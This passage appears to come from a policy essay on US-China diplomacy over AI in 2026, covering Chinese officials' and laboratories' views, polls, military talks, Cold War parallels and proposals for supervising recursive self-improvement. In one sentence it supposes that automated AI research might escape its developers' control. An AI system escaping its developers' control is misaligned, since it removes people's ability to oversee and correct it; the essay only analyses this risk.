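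Fu's November article, which appeared on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper, is probably a better guide to how the security establishment thinks. He complains that institutions lag behind technology, and wants faster legislation on AI. He also wants officials to prepare for the worst, use AI to detect threats, and strengthen the country's own research. A government that followed his advice would take AI's dangers seriously and try harder to keep up with the United States.

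### What Chinese laboratories say

Chinese companies are also moving toward automated research. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These remarks don't show that either company has a working system, and "self-training" could mean much less than full automation. But they suggest that supervision of recursive self-improvement would have to cover several Chinese laboratories, not just a government project.

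The post's author has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may expect automated research to improve their products but not to escape their control. They would then be less eager to race for a decisive advantage, but also less willing to accept expensive limits. Chinese officials who heard mainly from companies like these might not think racing dangerous enough to justify restraint.

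### Public opinion

The American public is more favourable to a slow pace than the administration is. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. That agrees with the poll in which 64% opposed superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. KJZZ reports that voters of both parties in the November elections opposed unrestricted growth of data centres, though many object to noise and pollution rather than superintelligence.

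Comparable Chinese polls are hard to find. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population. People who are optimistic about today's products may also want superintelligence to come slowly. The polls suggest that an American president could defend a slow path to voters. They are much weaker evidence about China, where public opinion also has less direct influence on policy.

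### Crisis management or a first step

Most of what the two governments agreed in 2026 would help them avoid an accidental conflict. Their armed forces also met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks are useful, but for reasons unrelated to AI.

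| Step in 2026 | What each side gives the other | Use for supervising a recursion |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Its view of the risks | Could settle definitions that a limit would need |
| Incident channel | News of an accident that has happened | Some, if companies must report accidents in automated research |
| Humans in major military decisions | An unwritten promise about using AI | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing yet | Depends on what they contain |
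| Military talks | Rules for encounters and crises | None |
| Trade truce | Postponed restrictions | Indirect, by keeping relations calm |

Neither government has offered to let the other inspect a laboratory or data centre, and neither has accepted any limit on automated research, so the year brought none of the signs that matter most for the proposal.

Some analysts doubt that the two countries will agree on much more. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States has a lead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop competing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. Zhu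 Feng of Nanjing University called Shenzhen the friendliest of the three meetings, but he does not expect summits to change relations substantively. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips, because Chinese officials no longer know whom in Washington they can talk to.

Others think modest talks are the right way to begin. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) cites analysts who consider the AI channel more important in the long run than the tariff truce. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.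 McGuire agrees that talking could build some confidence.

The Cold War gives this more hopeful view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They limited missiles in 1972 and accepted inspectors at each other's missile sites in 1987. But the agreement on inspections came 24 years after the one on the hotline, and 24 years from September 2026 is 2050. The two countries also negotiated in fear after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and Washington and Beijing do not yet seem to have a similar fear of AI.

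China's record with the United States is less encouraging. The 1998 agreement behind the Shanghai talks has not led to any limits on weapons. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but held no second round before Biden left office. Both presidents back the new dialogue, which ought to help, but it depends heavily on their personal relationship, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

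A more useful test would be whether the dialogue covers automated research at all. The governments could start by agreeing on what counts as a recursion and exchanging rough figures for how much of their laboratories' research AI does. This would require no inspectors, chip sales or slowdown, though the figures would be unverified and each side might fear revealing how far ahead or behind it was. If the governments could not agree on this much, they would have little chance of agreeing on a speed limit.
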